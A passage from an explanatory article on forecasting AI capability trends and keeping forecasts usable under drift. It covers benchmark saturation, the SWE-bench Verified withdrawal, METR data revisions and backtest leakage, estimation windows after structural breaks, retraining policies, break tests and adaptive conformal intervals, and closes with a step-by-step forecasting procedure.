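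The count of 29 depends on the unusual way Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. For a 500-question test on which the top model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 85%, this gives an index of 0.77, which counts as high saturation. Using the actual number of questions gives 0.003, which counts as very low. The two methods rank the benchmarks similarly, but they put only 18% of them in the same category.

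The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to 100%, so five models that all score 30% would count as saturated, though a new training method might soon raise all their scores. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create, saying that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Its staff had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. Akhtar and colleagues cite this case as a plateau in scores caused by the test rather than by a limit in the models.

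That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 84%. Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% is below that, but Claude Opus 5 later scored 97%, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty problems.

A model can pass a faulty test if its solution happens to take the exact form the test requires, or if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Scores above 84% are therefore doubtful evidence of better programming. Pimpale and colleagues were nearly right in forecasting that the best score would reach 90% around March 2026, but their forecast is less informative about coding ability than it would have been if the tests had been sound.

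Correcting the tests would raise the scores of models that wrote valid solutions and might lower the scores of models that relied on memory. Forecasters would again need anchors to compare the corrected scores with the old ones.

### Why backtests need the old values

Suppose we want to test a forecast of time horizons made at the end of 2025. METR's values at the time were 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, which was released 877 days later. An exponential curve through those two points doubles every 188 days and gives a time horizon of 8.9 hours for a model released a year after GPT-5.

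If we download the data after January 2026, the values are 3.5 and 214 minutes. The line then doubles every 148 days and gives a forecast of almost 20 hours. In a backtest, the forecaster would get credit for a prediction that nobody could have made from the data available in 2025. This is a form of leakage, even though both models came out before the cutoff.

A fair backtest therefore needs a copy of the data as it stood at each cutoff. METR makes this easier than most organisations do, because it publishes the values from both suites and a dated list of changes. The download date can affect results even within one suite. Costa used data saved in August, after the March correction, which is probably why his link has a slope of 1.21 rather than the 1.26 given by the January values.

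Outcomes need the same care as inputs. METR's original suite has results only for models released up to November 2025, so we can grade a forecast made on that scale for a 2026 model only by converting the new result through the seven anchors. Kinniment and colleagues' update of November 2026 changed the tasks again, so comparing forecasts from early 2025 with its results requires a second conversion, and the errors of the two conversions add up.

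## What keeps a forecast usable after its cutoff?

Newer data is the most reliable way to fix an outdated forecast. But new results can take years to arrive, and data from before a change may still be useful. Forecasters therefore also have to decide how much old data to use, when to refit, and how wide to make their prediction intervals in the meantime.

| Remedy | How it is meant to help | Main cost |
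|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from the latest results | Ignores results from conditions that no longer hold | Noise in the latest result goes straight into the forecast |
| A shorter estimation window | Removes data from before a structural break | Fewer observations, so a less certain estimate |
| Extrapolated parameters | Guess what retraining would have produced | Can be worse than leaving the model alone |
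| Retraining | Learns the changed relation | Computing, checking and waiting for outcomes |
| Adaptive intervals | Widen the stated range after a miss | Need many outcomes and don't improve the forecast itself |

### Recent scores and long averages

A benchmark usually reports one average over questions from many years. Thomas and colleagues used Chronos-2, the time-series foundation model, to forecast the next scores of their 19 frozen models. They compared its forecasts with that average, persistence and several other methods. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points on their 12 dated datasets and on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with published monthly results for 28 models.

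| Forecast of the next score | 12 datasets, yearly | 12 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Persistence reduced the error by about a third at yearly resolution, a fifth at monthly resolution and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. Chronos-2 was barely more accurate than persistence at yearly resolution and slightly less accurate on LiveCodeBench. It helped most with monthly scores on the 12 datasets, probably because one month's score is noisy and Chronos-2 can smooth out the noise.

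Memorised answers could have exaggerated the LiveCodeBench result, because some of its problems are older than the models' training cutoffs. When Thomas and colleagues restricted both the history and the forecasts to months after each model's cutoff, persistence still reduced the error by 39%. Older scores also predicted less accurately. Forecasts were off by 8.2 points on average when they used a month-old score, and by 18.7 when they used a year-old one.

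A forecasting method with a smaller error can still be worse at picking the best model. At yearly resolution, persistence and Chronos-2 both picked the best model more often than the long average did. At monthly resolution, persistence picked it less often than the long average, even though its error was smaller. If next month's questions are hard for every model, all 19 forecasts will be too high by a similar amount. Reducing that shared error makes the forecasts more accurate but doesn't change their ranking. Without the shared error, persistence's monthly advantage over the long average fell from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2's fell from 38% to 23%. Someone choosing between models should therefore backtest how often each forecasting method picks the best one.

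These series track frozen models, so there is no strong reason to expect their scores to keep rising. But the best AI models improve quickly, and repeating the latest record would nearly always give a forecast that is too low. For a capability trend, the closest equivalent to repeating the last value is to start from it and estimate the growth rate from recent data. The forecaster then has to decide how much data counts as recent.

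### How much old data to keep after a break

The obvious answer is to discard everything from before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this is often a mistake. Suppose we forecast next quarter's growth as the average of the last v quarters, of which v₁ came before a break and v₂ came after it. The break changed average growth by δ, and growth varies randomly around its average with standard deviation σ. In this simple case, their formula becomes

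mean squared error = σ² + δ²(v₁/v)² + σ²/v

The first term is next quarter's random shock, which no choice of window can remove. The second is the squared bias from including old data, and the third is the variance from having only v observations. A longer window raises the second term and lowers the third.

In an invented example, an index of AI capability has quarterly shocks of 2 points, and its growth changed four quarters ago. The table shows the sum of the last two terms.

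| Window | No change in growth | Change of 1 point a quarter | Change of 3 points a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 quarters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 quarters | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 16 quarters | 0.25 | 0.81 | 5.31 |

After a change of 1 point, the best of these windows includes four quarters of outdated data. After a change of 3 points, any outdated data does harm. Rearranging the formula shows that adding v₁ old observations helps only if

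(δ/σ)² < 1/v₁ + 1/v₂

An error in the growth rate affects distant forecasts more, as in Farmer and Lafond's formula. With a 3-point change, the typical error in the growth rate is 1 point for the four-quarter window and 2.3 points for the 16-quarter window. After eight quarters, these add about 8 and 18 points to the forecast error.

Old data is also more useful if results are noisier after the break than before it. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two to three observations per estimated parameter. A straight trend line has two parameters, so it needs at least four to six AI models. METR's original data included seven frontier models from 2024, just above that range.

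#### When nobody knows the date of the break

The formula requires the date and size of the break, and both are hard to estimate soon after it happens. *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* (2020) measures the error in the estimated date, using simulations with 100 observations. When the break came halfway through, the standard estimate was typically off by 11 observations. When only five observations followed the break, it was typically off by 43. A method that works backwards from the latest observation reduced this error to 24, still almost five times the number of observations since the break.

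A forecaster can backtest several windows and use the one with the smallest error. Pesaran and Timmermann expect this to work well for large, clear breaks. For small breaks, they expect better results from averaging the forecasts of several windows, because averaging doesn't require finding the date of the break. METR's doubling times of 197, 131 and 89 days come from three windows on one series. Averaging the three growth rates gives a doubling time of about 125 days.

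*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives a rule that compares long and short windows of past data by their errors on recent observations. In one of its examples, the mean of the data changes from μ₁ to μ₂ halfway through 500 observations. An average over all 500 is roughly halfway between the two, so its squared error on the latest 250 observations is about (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4 higher than that of a short window containing only data from after the change. The rule rejects the long window if this difference exceeds a threshold.

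Choosing a window this way need not make forecasts much less accurate when nothing has changed. In simulations without a break, the selection method in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) had an error close to that of using all the data.

The best training window for a language model depends on the subject. Thomas and colleagues found that models trained only on the last five years of web text usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical abstracts better than models trained on all years. On arXiv papers, neither approach had a clear advantage. Testing both approaches on the most recent year's text identified the better one for the following year in 97% of cases.

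### Extrapolating a model's parameters

Retraining a large model is expensive, so it would be useful to predict its future parameters from the way they have changed so far. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether this works. They trained a model on one period's data, continued training it on the next period's, and saved the parameters θ each time. Then they compared the latest saved version with three alternatives:

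- **Averaging** takes the mean of the saved versions.
- **Downscaling** multiplies the latest parameters by a number α between 0 and 1, which shrinks them all towards zero.
- **Extrapolation** continues the latest change: θ(t) + α × [θ(t) − θ(t−1)].

The table shows average accuracy on later periods for four classification tasks. The last row shows results for a model trained on all the data up to the cutoff.

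| Method | Yearbook portraits | News headlines | arXiv titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Average of versions | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
| Extrapolation | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |
| Trained on all past data | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% |

No method reliably beat the latest version. Training on all past data beat it on satellite images, but only by half a point, about as much as results varied between repeated runs. Downscaling matched the latest version on all four tasks because the best α was 1, which leaves the model unchanged. When Madaan and colleagues used small language models to summarise news from the next two years, downscaling improved average perplexity only from 7.58 to 7.56, and extrapolation worsened it to 9.27.

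Madaan and colleagues also chose α for the extrapolation method using future data. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so moving the parameters backwards would have worked better than continuing the trend.

Extrapolating a neural network's parameters can fail partly because different parameters can produce the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions. A difference between two saved versions of a network may therefore reflect chance in training as well as a change in the world. Extrapolation did work in a simulated linear regression, where each parameter had only one correct value at each point in time and followed a smooth path. The slope of a capability trend line is also well defined, but extrapolating a change in slope still assumes that the change will continue.

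### What retraining costs and how much it helps

Rahman and Tabassum compared four policies for their credit model over the nine years after its cutoff. Recalibrating adjusts the predicted probabilities but keeps the ranking of borrowers. They assumed that recalibrating costs 1 unit and retraining costs 5. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the sum of the average yearly changes in AUC and in calibration error.

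| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when drift is high | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Retraining every year gave the best AUC and calibration. The fourth policy compared each year's borrowers with those of recent years and updated the model when the difference was large enough. It achieved 62% of the gain in AUC with one retraining and two recalibrations. At the study's prices, these updates cost 7 units, not 12. The other 5 units may be for the initial training, which the first policy's cost of zero excludes.

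The results for the fourth policy are probably too favourable. Rahman and Tabassum tried 69 combinations of thresholds on the same nine years they used for the comparison, then chose one with low volatility. A lender in 2010 couldn't have chosen thresholds this way. The policy's lower volatility is also weak evidence in its favour, because its 95% interval (0.026 to 0.069) is almost the same as the one for yearly retraining (0.028 to 0.066). A version with one fewer recalibration had higher volatility (0.035) but a lower calibration error (0.026), so a steadier policy isn't always better.

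In a second comparison, the study at the bank ING, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues retrained one set of models every month and another only when a detector found a change in the series. Using the detector cut the number of retrainings by 50–67%. The error with the detector was lower than with monthly retraining for seven of the 16 series, the same for one and higher for eight. On average, it was 0.8% higher.

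Most of that average comes from the memory use of machine 3, where the error was 19.2% higher. This machine had short, sudden changes. After each alarm, the detector stops until it has enough new data for a reference, so it can miss a change that follows soon after. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest retraining every month for series like this one and using the detector for the rest.

Refitting an AI trend line takes seconds, so computing time is no reason to delay it. But a forecaster who refits after every surprise will fit the line to noise and replace each forecast before it is old enough to grade.

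### Tests for a structural break

Refitting on a fixed schedule, such as every January, requires no test, but it can leave a broken forecast in use for most of a year. A statistical test for breaks in the trend can prompt an earlier refit, but with data on only a dozen or so AI models, the usual tests either give false alarms easily or miss recent breaks.

The **Chow test** checks for a break at a date chosen in advance. It compares one line fitted to all the data with separate lines fitted before and after that date:

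F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors for the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two separate lines, n is the number of observations and k is the number of parameters per line. With 12 AI models and two parameters per line, an F above about 4.5 indicates a break at the 5% level.

The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the forecaster picks the date before seeing the results. Trying five dates and keeping the best would raise it to 23% if the five tests were independent. They overlap, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%. Ho and colleagues searched for an acceleration using a date chosen from the data, and their method gave a false detection in 38% of simulations.

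The **CUSUM test** can detect a break without a known break date. It adds up the errors of successive one-step forecasts, each divided by its standard deviation, and signals a break if the total moves too far from zero. The threshold is high enough to keep false alarms rare, but this makes recent breaks hard to detect. With ten forecasts, the total has to reach about 9 by the end to signal a break at the 5% level. If the break came just before the last four forecasts, each would have to miss by more than two standard deviations in the same direction.

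The economists Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed a test of the forecasts themselves, which compares the average error after the cutoff with the average error on the data used for fitting. This is close to what forecast users want to know. But a fitted line usually has smaller errors on the data it was fitted to than on new data, especially when there are few data points. For a line fitted to eight equally spaced points, the expected squared error on the next point is about 2.1 times the average squared error on the eight, even if nothing has changed. With so few points, the test gives too many false alarms unless it is corrected for this.

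Repeating any of these tests raises the chance of a false alarm. A separate test at the 5% level every quarter for three years would give at least one false alarm 46% of the time if the tests were independent. Tests designed for continuous monitoring use stricter thresholds to keep that chance low, which makes them slower to detect a real break.

### Intervals that widen after a miss

Conformal prediction uses the sizes of past errors to build an interval around a new forecast. Suppose nine earlier forecasts missed by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 doublings. For an 80% interval, we multiply 0.8 by 10 (the number of past errors plus one) to get 8, then take the eighth-smallest error. The interval is therefore the new forecast plus or minus 0.8 doublings. It has an 80% chance of containing the outcome if the new error is equally likely to have any rank among all ten errors, but drift tends to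 make new errors larger than old ones, which lowers that chance.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after each outcome:

1. Choose a target miss rate α, such as 0.2, and a step size γ, such as 0.05. Start with α₁ = α.
2. Use the past errors to build an interval with coverage 1 − α(t).
3. When the outcome arrives, set err(t) to 1 if it is outside the interval and 0 if it is inside.
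4. Calculate the next miss rate: α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t)).

In this example, a miss lowers α(t) from 0.20 to 0.16, so the next interval aims for 84% coverage. A hit raises α(t) by 0.01, so four hits cancel one miss. In the long run, one outcome in five therefore falls outside the interval.

The long-run miss rate approaches the target however the data change. After T forecasts, the difference between the two is at most

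[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γT)

Here, the gap between the miss rate and its target after T forecasts is at most 17/T. After 20 forecasts that limit is 85 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Bringing the miss rate within 5 points of the target could take 340 forecasts, or 85 years of quarterly forecasts.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that this guarantee is weaker than the usual one for conformal prediction, because coverage holds only on average over the whole sequence. Coverage isn't guaranteed for any particular forecast or year. The intervals could miss every outcome during a sudden acceleration, then become wide enough later to bring the average back up.

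Adaptive intervals can also become infinite when there are few past errors. Suppose there are nine. After three misses in a row, α(t) is 0.08, and the rule requires the tenth-smallest error, which doesn't exist. The method also adjusts slowly when forecasts are distant. If we forecast two years ahead every quarter, we will have made eight forecasts before we can score the first one. Adaptive intervals therefore suit a bank's weekly forecasts much better than a forecast of AI capability in 2028.

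### A procedure for an AI capability forecast

A capability forecast has few results to learn from and long lags, so its uncertainty has to come mainly from backtests.

1. **Archive the data.** Save every score used in the fit, with its release date, the version of the tasks, the agent software, the scoring rule and the download date. Thomas and colleagues recommend keeping dates in evaluation data generally.

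2. **Backtest at several cutoffs.** At each past cutoff, use only the data available then, and choose the window by the same rule as in the real forecast. Include a simple alternative, such as continuing the average growth of the last two years.

3. **Publish the error at each lag.** Suppose a time-horizon forecast has a root mean squared error of 0.9 doublings at 12 months, from five cutoffs, and 2.0 doublings at 24 months, from three. Publish the number of cutoffs as well, and say whether their test periods overlap.

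4. **Widen the intervals to match.** If errors are roughly normal and independent, an 80% interval based on five of them should extend about 1.5 times the typical error in each direction. A forecast of 10 hours at 12 months then has an interval of about 4 to 25 hours. With three errors the multiplier is about 1.6, so a forecast of 40 hours at 24 months has an interval of roughly 4 to 390 hours. That may look too wide to be useful, but a narrower one would need better evidence than three backtests.

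5. **Name the result that will force a refit.** One possible rule is to refit when two frontier models in a row fall outside the 80% interval on the same side. If the errors were independent, this would happen by chance for 2% of pairs, whereas a single model would fall outside 20% of the time. A badly estimated slope affects both models, so the true false-alarm rate is higher, and the backtests can show how often the rule would have been triggered. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had about twice the horizon that METR's long-run line implied. With an interval narrower than a factor of two, this rule would probably have forced a refit by the end of November 2025.

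After a refit, forecasters should keep the old forecast public and continue to score it. If they replace each forecast as soon as it fails, the record will contain only young forecasts, and nobody will be able to measure the error at long lags.
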